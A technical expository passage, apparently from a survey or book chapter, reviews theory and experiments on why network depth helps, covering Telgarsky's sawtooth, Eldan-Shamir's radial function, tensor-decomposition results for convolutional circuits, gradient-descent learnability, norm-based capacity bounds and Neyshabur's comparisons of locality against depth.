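The tent function takes two ReLU units. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the tent as a reusable module. When one copy feeds another, the first copy's output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, and the second copy traces a whole triangle. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output falls back to 0, and the second copy traces the triangle again in reverse. The result has two teeth and four straight pieces.

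Each additional copy doubles the number of teeth. After $k$ copies the graph is a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ teeth and $2^k$ pieces. Ten copies use only 20 units and give 512 teeth and 1,024 pieces.

With one hidden layer and a single input, each ReLU unit switches on or off at one point and so contributes at most one bend. A layer of $m$ units gives at most $m+1$ pieces, and matching the sawtooth takes at least 1,023 units. The same counting works for deeper networks. The first hidden layer cuts the line into at most $m+1$ pieces. Within each piece, the input to every second-layer unit is a straight line, so each unit adds at most one bend there and the piece splits into at most $m+1$ smaller ones. With $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units, the number of pieces is therefore at most

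$$(m+1)^L$$

Summing piecewise linear functions at most adds their bends, while feeding one into another can multiply their numbers of pieces. The maximum number of linear pieces in a ReLU network with one input therefore grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. With two hidden layers of equal width, such a network needs at least 31 units in each layer, or 62 in all, to produce 1,024 pieces.

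A shallow network might still come close to the sawtooth without matching every piece. Telgarsky ruled this out with a small classification problem. Take the 1,024 points $0, \frac{1}{1024}, \frac{2}{1024}, \dots$ and label them alternately 0 and 1. The ten-copy sawtooth equals 0 or 1 at exactly the right points and makes no mistakes. A function with $t$ straight pieces can cross the decision threshold of ½ at most $2t-1$ times, so its predictions form at most $2t$ runs. In a run of three or more points, at least a third of the predictions must be wrong, because the labels alternate. With $n$ points the error rate is at least

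$$\frac{n-4t}{3n}$$

A network with one hidden layer of 100 units computes a function with at most 101 pieces, so it misclassifies at least 20% of the points, even though it is five times the size of the deep network that classifies them all correctly.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the idea to any depth. For every whole number $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64. The same limit applies to shallow convolutional networks with ReLUs and max pooling, but the deep network in the theorem is not convolutional.

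The theorem's exponential bound exceeds the size of the deep network only when $k$ is large enough. At $k=10$ the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out only shallow networks of up to 1,024 units. At $k=20$ the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and the theorem rules out every network of up to 20 layers and about a million units.

The ten-copy sawtooth is also an extreme target. It rises or falls with a slope of 1,024 everywhere, so moving the input by a thousandth swings the output from one end of its range to the other. It would be surprising if the boundary between pictures of cats and dogs looked like that. Telgarsky also proved a limit on what depth can do. For a network with $p$ weights and $l$ layers, and somewhat more than $8pl^2$ randomly labeled points (the exact number includes a logarithmic factor), with high probability no setting of the weights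 gets more than three quarters of the labels right. Depth lets a small network compute some very complicated functions, but only a tiny fraction of them.

### One extra layer in many dimensions

Eldan and Shamir found a less steep function that shows the benefit of going from one hidden layer to two. Their function of $d$ inputs is approximately radial, meaning that its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. When $d$ is large enough, a network with two hidden layers and a width of about $d^{19/4}$ (times a constant) can express it. For a particular input distribution, every network with one hidden layer has an expected squared error of at least some fixed positive constant $c$, unless its width exceeds $c\,e^{cd}$. The function's steepness grows only polynomially with $d$, so the difficulty does not come from exponentially fast oscillation.

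Two hidden layers do well because groups of units in the first layer approximate the square of each input, and the sum of their outputs approximates the squared distance from the origin. The second layer then only has to approximate a function of that one number.

Eldan and Shamir show why one hidden layer fails by writing a function as a sum of waves, each represented by a point whose direction and distance from the origin give the wave's direction and frequency. A unit in the first hidden layer depends on the input only through one weighted sum, so its output is constant in every direction perpendicular to its weights, and all its waves lie on a single line. When they account for the input distribution, this line thickens into a tube of fixed radius, so the waves of a network with $k$ units all lie within $k$ tubes through the origin. When the input dimension $d$ is high, each tube covers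 only about $e^{-d}$ of all directions. The radial target has many high-frequency waves, spread evenly over all directions, and the tubes miss most of them unless $k$ is exponentially large. The argument works for practically any nonlinear function in the units and for weights of any size.

This is a statement about growth rates, and "polynomial" does not mean small. At $d=100$, $d^{19/4}$ is already about 3 billion.

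Whether a function is hard for a shallow network also depends on the network's units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares Telgarsky's theorem to classical results about Boolean circuits, in which a shallow circuit needs exponentially many gates to match a deeper one. The best-known hard function for shallow circuits is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. But Eldan and Shamir note that a neural network with a single hidden layer of $d+1$ threshold units can compute the parity of $d$ bits. So a function that is hard for one kind of network may be easy for another, which is a reason to want theorems about convolutional networks in particular.

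### Linear regions in convolutional networks

When the input has many dimensions, linear regions take the place of the sawtooth's linear pieces. Each unit in the first hidden layer splits the input space in two along a flat boundary, and $n$ boundaries divide an $N$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{n}{i}$ regions. Later layers can divide these regions further. Researchers use the maximum number of linear regions an architecture can produce as a general measure of its expressivity.

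Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated the maximum number of linear regions for one convolutional layer and bounded the number for several. They concluded that deeper convolutional networks are more expressive than shallow ones, and that convolutional networks are more expressive per weight than fully connected ones.

The sawtooth is a simple example of this under locality and weight sharing. A 3×3 filter whose weights are all zero except the central one acts on each pixel separately, so ten hidden layers with two channels each can apply the ten-copy sawtooth to every pixel of a 32×32 greyscale image at once. Each of the 1,024 pixels then has 1,024 pieces of its own, so the map from image to output grid has $1{,}024^{1{,}024}$ regions. A single hidden layer with $w$ channels has $1{,}024\,w$ units and, by the formula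 above, at most $(2.72\,w)^{1{,}024}$ regions, so it would need at least 377 channels to have as many regions as the ten-layer network.

Region counts are weaker evidence than the theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir. Eldan and Shamir remark that such counts do not directly give a lower bound on approximation error. A function with a million tiny bends can be almost indistinguishable from a straight line. The counts are also maxima over all possible weights, and trained networks may not come close to them.

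### Convolutional circuits and tensor decompositions

The theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir are not about convolutional networks, and each concerns a specially built function. They leave open whether nearly all the functions a deep network computes are also easy for a shallow one. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua's *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) overcame both limitations for one family of convolutional networks.

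They divide an image into $N$ patches $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and apply the same $M$ functions $f_1,\dots,f_M$ to every patch, as a first convolutional layer with $M$ channels would. The score that the network gives to a class has the form

$$h(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{d_1,\dots,d_N=1}^{M} A_{d_1,\dots,d_N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_{d_i}(x_i)$$

Each term is the product of one feature from each patch, weighted by an entry of $A$. With two patches, $A$ is an $M\times M$ table, and with $N$ patches it is a tensor of order $N$, a table with $N$ indices and $M^N$ entries. For 16 patches and 10 features that is $10^{16}$ numbers, far too many to learn separately. A network of practical size has to build the table out of fewer numbers, and its architecture determines how it does so.

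The networks are called convolutional arithmetic circuits. They alternate 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at one position, with product pooling, which multiplies together the values in a window. They have no ReLUs. The shallow version has a single hidden layer of $Z$ channels and multiplies over all $N$ positions at once, which amounts to writing the table as

$$A=\sum_{z=1}^{Z} a_z\; v^{z,1}\otimes v^{z,2}\otimes\cdots\otimes v^{z,N}$$

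Here each $v^{z,i}$ is a list of $M$ weights, and $\otimes$ forms a larger table by multiplying every entry of one factor by every entry of the next. This is called the CP decomposition, and the smallest $Z$ that can produce the table is its CP-rank.

The deep version multiplies only two neighbouring positions at a time. Sixteen patches become eight blocks, then four, two and one, which takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ hidden layers. At level $l$ the network builds the tables for block $j$ from those of the two smaller blocks inside it:

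$$\phi^{l,j,\gamma}=\sum_{\alpha} a^{l,j,\gamma}_{\alpha}\;\phi^{l-1,2j-1,\alpha}\otimes\phi^{l-1,2j,\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ run over channels. This is a form of the Hierarchical Tucker decomposition. Any table that the shallow network can build, the deep one can build too, with only a polynomial increase in the number of weights.

A shallow network generally has to be far larger to match a deep one. Let $r$ be the smaller of $M$ and the number of channels in the first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for all weights of the deep network except a set of zero volume, the table it builds has a CP-rank of at least $r^{N/2}$. A shallow network needs at least that many channels to compute the same scores, and with fewer it can't approximate them arbitrarily well. With 16 patches, 10 features, 10 channels per layer and 10 classes, the deep network has 3,100 weights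 above its feature layer, while the shallow one needs at least 100 million channels.

The proof turns the table into a matrix whose rows are indexed by the features of the odd-numbered patches and whose columns are indexed by those of the even-numbered patches. Each term of the CP decomposition becomes a matrix of rank 1, so $Z$ terms give a rank of at most $Z$. In the deep network, the first level joins patch 1 to patch 2, patch 3 to patch 4 and so on, which generally gives matrices of rank $r$. At every later level, $\otimes$ multiplies the ranks of the two blocks it joins. In the example, the rank goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. Some choices of weights give a lower rank, but they occupy zero volume. So if the deep network's weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the shallow network needs exponentially many terms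 to compute the same function.

Cohen and colleagues also compared networks of intermediate depths and found that the size needed to make up for layers removed from a deep circuit grows doubly exponentially with the number removed.

The separation is just as strong with weight sharing, when the deep network uses the same filters at every position and the shallow one may use different filters. Neither network is universal once its weights are shared, but the shallow one is more limited. Its table becomes symmetric, so swapping two patches never changes the output, which means the output can't depend on where anything is in the image. The deep network with shared weights doesn't have this limitation.

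These results may not fully apply to the convolutional networks people use, because the networks they cover differ in several ways. Most importantly, they have no ReLUs. They also use product pooling, which is rare in practice, although the same circuits computed with logarithms are an architecture called SimNets, which has had some success in image recognition. The filters in their hidden layers are 1×1, so a unit's receptive field grows only through pooling, whereas in the ResNets of the earlier sections it grows mainly through 3×3 filters. Their pooling windows do not overlap.

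Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions*, put the ReLUs back by replacing the multiplication inside $\otimes$ with another operation on the two values $a$ and $b$. This operation is $\max(a,b,0)$ for max pooling and, up to scale, $\max(a,0)+\max(b,0)$ for average pooling. They found that the networks remain universal with max pooling but not with average pooling. A shallow network with average pooling adds up one term per patch over the whole image, so no term depends on two patches together, and the network can't detect that two things appear at once.

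Depth still has an advantage with ReLUs and max pooling, but a weaker one. Some functions that the deep network computes still require an exponentially larger shallow network, but it is no longer true that almost all do. Cohen and Shashua concluded that arithmetic circuits might be the better architecture if someone found a good way to train them. The strongest form of the theorem therefore does not hold for the networks in which researchers have seen test risk rise.

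### Pooling geometry

The rank argument depends on which patches the network joins first. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016) develops this point using the separation rank of a function. For a given split of the patches into two groups, the separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the function as a sum of products, where each product has one factor that depends only on the first group and one that depends only on the second. A rank of 1 means the network treats the two groups independently, and a high rank means it can model complicated interactions between them.

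In the 16-patch example, separating odd-numbered from even-numbered patches, the split used in the proof, gives a rank of at least 100 million. Separating the first eight patches from the last eight gives a rank of at most 10, because the network combines the two halves only at the final level, where it adds up one product for each of its 10 channels. The same network can therefore model very complex relations between neighbouring patches but only simple ones between distant halves of the image.

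A different pooling scheme reverses this. If the first level joined patch 1 to patch 9, patch 2 to patch 10 and so on, the interaction between the two halves could have a rank of 100 million. Each order of merging corresponds to a tree over the patches, and *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) explains that each tree gives its own tensor decomposition. The usual small square windows favour interactions between nearby pixels. This suits photographs, because their nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones. Someone working with other data could choose a pooling scheme to match.

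A shallow network's separation rank is at most proportional to its size however the patches are split, so it favors no particular split. Part of the benefit of depth therefore comes from a built-in assumption about which parts of the input belong together, and this assumption can be wrong for a given task. This goes beyond pure expressivity, because it concerns which functions a network can represent with few units as well as which it can represent at all.

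### Approximation error layer by layer

Most approximation theorems fix the depth in advance and bound the error of the final output. A better bound at greater depth may then call for entirely different weights in the early layers. Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks*, instead built a single network of fixed width that gives a usable approximation at every layer from the fourth onwards. For a function $f$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any whole number $N\ge 2$, the network has width $3dN+2d+4$. The approximation $\Phi_\ell$ that one reads off at layer $\ell+4$ satisfies

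$$\|f-\Phi_\ell\| \le (2d+1)\,\omega(N^{-\ell})$$

where $\omega(t)$ measures how much $f$ changes, on average, when the input moves by a distance of at most $t$. If $f$ never changes faster than its input and $N=2$, every extra layer halves the bound. With two inputs the width is 20 and the bound is $5\times 2^{-\ell}$, which drops below 0.01 at layer 13. Adding layers never requires changing the earlier ones, because each new layer supplies a correction to the previous approximation, much as a residual block does.

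The method divides the input space into ever finer grid cells. ReLU units work out which cell the input is in, and two sine units in each layer turn the cell's label into an approximation of the average value of $f$ there. At layer 13 in the example there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, cells. A network this small can store so many averages only by packing them into the digits of a few extremely precise weights. It therefore saves units partly by replacing a larger number of weights with more precise ones, and it may need more precision than real hardware offers. The network is also fully connected. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether training could find equally good approximations.

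### What the theorems compare

These theorems all fix a target function and compare the sizes of the networks that can represent it, either exactly (the maximum) or to within some error (the sawtooth and the radial function). They concern only approximation error, one of the three parts of test risk. They prove that suitable weights exist but do not address how training would find them. The separations between deep and shallow networks do not depend on the number of training images.

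Expressivity is a good candidate for explaining why the first added layers help. At a fixed size, a deep network may come much closer to the best predictor than a shallow one, especially if the target is built in stages from simpler functions. But adding blocks to a ResNet never raises its approximation error, so expressivity alone cannot explain a rise in test risk. That would take a second argument linking the larger set of functions to a larger estimation error.

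## Does greater expressive power lead to lower test risk?

Expressive power can lower test risk only if training finds the functions that deeper networks can represent with fewer parameters, and if those functions predict new images well.

### Fitting the training set takes width

For convolutional networks, researchers often cite the expressivity results in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2018). The main theorem applies when the last hidden layer has at least as many units (channels times positions) as there are training images, $N$. Let $F$ be the matrix whose rows are the layer's outputs for each image. Nguyen and Hein proved that some setting of the weights makes these rows linearly independent, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The equation $F\lambda = y$ then has a solution for every list of labels $y$, so the network with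 output weights $\lambda$ fits those labels exactly, even if they are random.

The theorem allows weight sharing and max pooling. It assumes that no patch of one image is identical to a patch of another, which adding a tiny amount of noise ensures. A single convolutional layer is enough, and it needs $N/P$ filters if each filter has $l$ weights and is applied at $P$ positions. The network then has $Nl/P$ filter weights, $N$ constants (one per unit) and $N$ output weights, which is fewer than $3N$ in total when $l < P$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and without padding a 3×3 filter is applied at 900 positions of a 32×32 image. Using 56 filters gives 50,400 units, and the whole network has 102,312 weights and constants. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units would have about 154 million.

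So a network can fit its training set without extra layers, and perhaps even without learning features. Nguyen and Hein proved that, with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, random weights below the wide layer give linearly independent rows with probability one.

They checked this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. They kept the depth fixed and varied the number of filters in the first layer. The errors in the table appear to be counts of misclassified images.

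| Filters | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 89 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training errors | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test errors | 151 | 132 | 174 | 124 | 143 | 141 | 120 | 140 | 117 | 139 |

The first layer reaches the theorem's 60,000 units at 89 filters, but the network fitted every training image with only 30 filters and 20,280 units, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Test error ranges from about 1.2% to 1.7%, with no trend as the number of filters grows tenfold. All the networks have the same depth, so the experiment can't show whether extra layers help.

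The same experiment suggests why the ability to fit any labels is weak evidence about performance on new images. At 100 filters, the rows of $F$ were barely independent. Their smallest singular value, which measures how far they are from dependence, was about $10^{-6}$. To fit the least favourable label vector of length 1, output weights attached directly to this layer would need a length of about 900,000. A network with such large weights would probably give very different answers for two nearly identical images.

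### How many linear regions trained networks have

Telgarsky's separation relies on the exponential number of linear pieces that a deep ReLU network can have. But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, in ordinary networks with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, regardless of how many layers those units form.

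A unit adds a bend wherever its input crosses its threshold. To add many bends, a unit needs an input that crosses the threshold many times, which takes very steep slopes or very precise coordination among the weights, and random weights have neither. The ten-copy sawtooth has 1,024 pieces with 20 units, while a random network with 20 units would have roughly 20. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

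Training changed the number of pieces along a line very little. In fully connected networks that reached 95–98% test accuracy on MNIST, this number dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of the number of units throughout.

MNIST is easy, and a harder task might lead the network to create more regions. In a follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same two researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. Their theory predicts $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions at the start of training, while the general upper bound for this architecture is $(1+32+496)^3$, or about 148 million. The number of regions rose as the network memorised more labels, but it never exceeded a small multiple of the initial number.

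The theorem in the follow-up assumes that no two connections share a weight, so it does not cover convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick expect the same result for these networks but haven't worked out the details. They conclude that depth may help more through its effect on optimisation than through expressivity.

### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

Training fails even on some targets that need many regions. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies an example based on the Cantor set. The construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for $n$ rounds. Positive examples come from the pieces that remain, and negative examples come from the gaps. A ReLU network of width 10 and depth $2n+1$ can classify every example correctly, because each block of layers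 folds the pieces on top of one another, much as the sawtooth does. With only one hidden layer, the number of units needed grows exponentially with $n$.

Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If many come from the first, large gaps, a shallow network can classify most examples correctly. In the hardest version, all the negative examples come from the tiny gaps of the last round, and a shallow network does little better than guessing.

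A deep network can represent this hardest version, but gradient descent gets nowhere. The pieces that remain after $n'$ rounds have a total length of $(2/3)^{n'}$, so for large enough $n'$ it is unlikely that any bend of the randomly initialised network falls inside one of them. The network is then linear on every piece. Within each piece, the positive and the negative examples are symmetric around the same midpoint, so their effects on the gradient cancel. For a network of depth $t$ and width $k$, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

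$$n > n' > \frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)}$$

With 100 layers of 100 units and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 43.2, so 45 rounds are enough. The network could represent the 45-round target exactly, since that takes depth 91. But with at least 90% probability, it starts with half its answers wrong and an average gradient of zero. Gradients from small random batches of examples are not exactly zero, but they are mostly noise.

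Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. When they spread the negative examples evenly over the levels, deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as they moved the negative examples to the finer levels. Most of the other fractals they tried gave similar results, but on the Sierpinski triangle wide networks did well in every case. They conjectured that gradient descent on a deep network fails whenever shallow networks cannot beat guessing.

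*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this conjecture. A class of networks weakly approximates a target if its best member beats the trivial predictor by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially as the problem gets harder. If depth-3 networks can't weakly approximate a target even with super-polynomial width, gradient descent on a deeper network makes almost no progress in any polynomial number of steps.

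The proof uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight, as a function of the input. Near a standard random initialization, this function is fairly smooth, so a depth-3 network can approximate it. The gradient of the loss for that weight depends on the correlation between this function and the target. If a target has almost no correlation with anything a depth-3 network computes, it also has almost none with these derivatives, so every gradient is tiny. Telgarsky's sawtooth is such a target, so gradient descent cannot learn it even in networks deep enough to represent it perfectly.

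A network with one hidden layer can also compute parity. But Malach and colleagues show that when the parity covers an unknown subset of the input bits, no algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data can efficiently learn which subset.

The theorem about gradient descent assumes exact gradients over the whole data distribution, a fixed number of inputs and smooth activation functions. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent on small batches, which practitioners use. It also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's radial function, because a network with one hidden layer seems to do somewhat better than guessing on that function.

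So depth is most likely to help with targets that a shallow network can learn in part. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that real data are often like this, since shallow networks do fairly well on them and deep networks do better. There are now proofs for some artificial targets of this kind. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a function indicating whether a point lies inside a ball is learnable. In an earlier experiment with this target, depth-3 networks outperformed depth-2 networks, even when the depth-2 networks had many more weights.

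Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, found a target with a much larger gap. The input is $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The target multiplies the inputs within blocks of two, four, eight and so on, up to all $d$, then adds up these products with weights that make every block size equally important. With 1,024 inputs there are ten block sizes, and six of them involve at least $\sqrt{d} = 32$ inputs.

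Ren and colleagues proved that a network with a constant number of layers, polynomially many smooth units and moderately sized weights behaves almost like a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt{d}$, so it misses the large blocks. When $d$ is large enough, its root-mean-square error is at least a quarter of the target's size. A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of $d$ can learn the pairs first, multiply them into blocks of four in the next layer, and so on for larger blocks.

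This doesn't contradict Malach and colleagues, because a shallow network can compute the products of pairs and therefore do better than guessing. However, Ren and colleagues trained one layer and one weight at a time, using a special architecture whose layers multiply their inputs. It is an open question whether ordinary training of a standard network would succeed.

### Predictions for excess depth

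A deeper ResNet can copy a shallower one, so its approximation error is never higher. The same is true of a plain stack of ReLU layers. A new layer leaves its input unchanged if each filter is 1 at the centre of its own channel and 0 everywhere else, because the incoming values have already passed through a ReLU and none are negative. If test risk depended only on approximation error, it would fall with depth and then flatten out.

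A rise in test risk has to come from estimation error. The classical way to bound this error uses the VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that an architecture can label in every possible way. With $n$ examples, the gap between training and test error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{V/n}$. Hanin and Rolnick note that theorists use the maximum number of linear regions to bound $V$. Telgarsky's result on random labels, from the previous section, implies that $V$ is at most about $8pl^2$ for $p$ weights and $l$ layers, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding layers at fixed width raises both $p$ and $l$, so this bound on $V$ grows roughly as the cube of depth, which allows test risk to follow a U-shape as depth increases.

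But the bound is far too loose to explain the experiments. The ResNets of width 64 have about 21 million weights at 34 layers and 60 million at 100 layers, which puts the limit on $V$ at roughly 190 billion and 4.8 trillion. With the 25,000 training images that Nichani and colleagues used, the square root is in the thousands or higher at both depths, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

The argument also predicts that widening a network does harm. Doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples $p$ and does not change $l$, so the limit on $V$ roughly quadruples. Yet widening an interpolating ResNet lowered test loss, so if capacity causes the rise in test loss at large depth, it must be a kind of capacity that increases with depth but not with width. The number of linear regions is a poor candidate, because in practice it depends mostly on how many units a network has and very little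 on how they are arranged.

### Measuring capacity by the size of the weights

The size of the weights is a better candidate, because it treats width and depth differently. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, put no limit on width. They define the cost of a function at depth $L$ as the smallest sum of squared weights with which a fully connected ReLU network of that depth can compute it, divided by $L$:

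$$R_L(f) = \min_{\phi\,:\,f_\phi = f} \frac{\|\phi\|^2}{L}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for all the weights and constants. Allowing more units cannot increase $R_L(f)$, because the minimum is then taken over more networks. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises squared weights, amounts to adding a multiple of $R_L(f)$ to the training loss.

Parkinson and colleagues compared two learners that trade training loss against this cost, one at depth 2 and one at depth 3. The input is a pair of $d$-dimensional unit vectors, and the target is a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles applied to $\sqrt d$ times their inner product. The depth-3 learner reaches any error $\epsilon$ with on the order of $d^{15}/\epsilon^2$ examples. The depth-2 learner has an expected squared error of at least 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in $d$, even if an oracle that knows the target chooses the best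 trade-off for it.

The depth-2 learner fails because fitting the examples takes a much lower cost than approximating the target. With high probability, a depth-2 network can fit $n$ examples exactly at a cost that grows only slightly faster than $n$, and the learner's cost never exceeds this. Any depth-2 network close to the target has a cost exponential in $d$, so the learner instead returns a lower-cost function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. At depth 3, a network with a cost on the order of $M = d^{5/2}$ comes close to the target. The gap between training and test loss is at most on the order of $M^3/\sqrt n$, and setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives $n = M^6/\epsilon^2 = d^{15}/\epsilon^2$.

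Can the deeper learner lose? Parkinson and colleagues proved that it can't lose by much in their sense. If the depth-2 learner masters a target with a number of examples polynomial in $d$, so does the depth-3 learner. The proof uses the copying argument with its price included. Since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an extra layer can carry the input through unchanged, and this gives

$$R_3(f) \le \tfrac{4d}{3} + \tfrac43 R_2(f)$$

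The number of examples guaranteed to be enough for the depth-3 learner is polynomial in the number the depth-2 learner needs, but it grows roughly as the sixth power. Parkinson and colleagues think their bounds are loose and that fewer examples would do. Still, their theorem allows the deeper learner to need many more examples on some targets, which could mean a higher test risk on a dataset of fixed size.

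Layers that only copy their input can also make a bound misleading at larger depths. Bounds of the kind Parkinson and colleagues use for depth 3 contain the product of the sizes of all the layers, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that copies 64 units has 64 weights equal to 1, so its size is 8. Each such layer multiplies the bound by 8, although the network computes the same function and has the same test risk. So a bound that grows with depth does not show that test risk grows.

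The comparison covers only depths 2 and 3, and only learners that successfully minimise a combination of training loss and weight size. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how the path of training would affect the result. Their target also oscillates faster as $d$ grows, which they acknowledge may not be typical of the functions people want to learn in practice.

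## How much of the benefit comes from sparse connections rather than depth?

Depth and local connections usually come together, because a network with small filters needs many layers before any unit depends on a large part of the image. So adding layers to a convolutional network can't show by itself whether depth or locality lowers test risk. According to the sparsity account, much of the benefit comes from the local connections, because the training images don't have to determine the weights that a local layer leaves out. Testing this requires comparing networks of different depths, with and without local connections.

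### One convolutional layer against eight

Neyshabur built two networks without pooling or residual connections, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of convolution. The deep network has eight convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, followed by two fully connected layers, for a depth of 10. The shallow network has one convolutional layer with 9×9 filters that move two pixels at a time, followed by two fully connected layers, for a depth of 3.

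Each network has a locally connected and a fully connected counterpart. Neyshabur chose the number of channels so that both fully connected versions had roughly 256 million weights, and trained every network for 400 and 4,000 epochs. The table gives each network's CIFAR-10 test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Weights (millions) | 400 epochs | 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 88.84 | 89.79 |
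| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.13 | 86.07 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 64.78 | 63.62 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 84.14 | 87.05 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 81.52 | 85.86 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 72.77 | 78.63 |

After 4,000 epochs, removing weight sharing lowers the deep network's score by 3.7 points and the shallow one's by 1.2. Removing locality as well lowers the scores by a further 22.5 and 7.2 points. Locality therefore matters much more than weight sharing at both depths.

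The benefit of depth depends on how the network is connected. The deep network leads the shallow one by 2.7 points when both are convolutional and by 0.2 when both are locally connected, but trails by 15 when both are fully connected. At 400 epochs the deep network's lead was 4.7 points with convolution and 4.6 with local connections, but the shallow networks kept improving after that while the deep ones barely changed. Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of depth is to save memory and computation.

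Results on the other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-100 after 4,000 epochs, the shallow convolutional network was slightly ahead of the deep one (62.51% against 62.26%), and the shallow locally connected network was ahead by more than 6 points. On SVHN, the deep network led by about 2 points with either kind of connection.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the networks differ so much in size. The shallow convolutional network has 138 million weights, about 95 times as many as the deep one's 1.45 million. Neyshabur's formulas imply that only about 36,000 of the shallow network's weights are in its convolutional layer, and nearly all the rest are in the fully connected layer above it. The shallow network therefore needs an enormous dense layer to come close to the deep network's accuracy. This supports the point about efficiency but doesn't show how much depth helps at equal size.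 When Neyshabur scaled the networks up to around a billion weights, the deep convolutional network did better than the shallow one on all three datasets, though those runs lasted 400 epochs, which favours the deep network.

### Counting the bits in a network

Neyshabur explains the advantage of sparse connections through description length, the number of bits needed to write a network down. Fix a code for networks before seeing any data, such that no code word is the beginning of another. Let $|d(f)|$ be the number of bits the code uses for the network $f$. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples, every network satisfies

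$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{|d(f)| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The simplest code lists all the weights. With 16 bits per weight, the deep convolutional network takes $1.45 \text{ million} \times 16 = 23.2$ million bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the fraction under the root is about 232 and the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 15. This bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. To get below 1, the code would have to describe the network in fewer than 100,000 bits, the length of a list of 6,250 weights.

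A better code exploits zeros. Suppose that an architecture allows $N$ weights, that $s$ of them are not zero, and that these take $k$ distinct values of $b$ bits each. Neyshabur proves that one can replace $|d(f)|$ and the logarithm beside it by

$$kb + s\log(kN) + 2\log N + \log(2N/\delta)$$

The first term counts the bits needed to store the values. The second counts the bits needed to record where each non-zero weight is and which value it has. The architecture's full size $N$ enters only through logarithms, so a training method can search a huge dense network without raising the bound much, as long as it ends up with few non-zero weights. Suppose a network keeps one million of 256 million possible weights, all with different values. Each weight takes 16 bits for its value and about 48 to record its position and which value it has. The total is 64 million bits, compared with 4.1 billion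 for storing all 256 million weights. The bound drops from about 202 to about 25, which is still far above 1.

Weight sharing reduces $k$, but it reduces the second term only if the sharing follows a pattern. In a convolution, one short rule specifies every position where a filter weight recurs. If arbitrary pairs of weights were equal, the code would still need an entry for each connection. Neyshabur infers that pushing weights towards equal values shouldn't help by itself, and focuses on making them zero.

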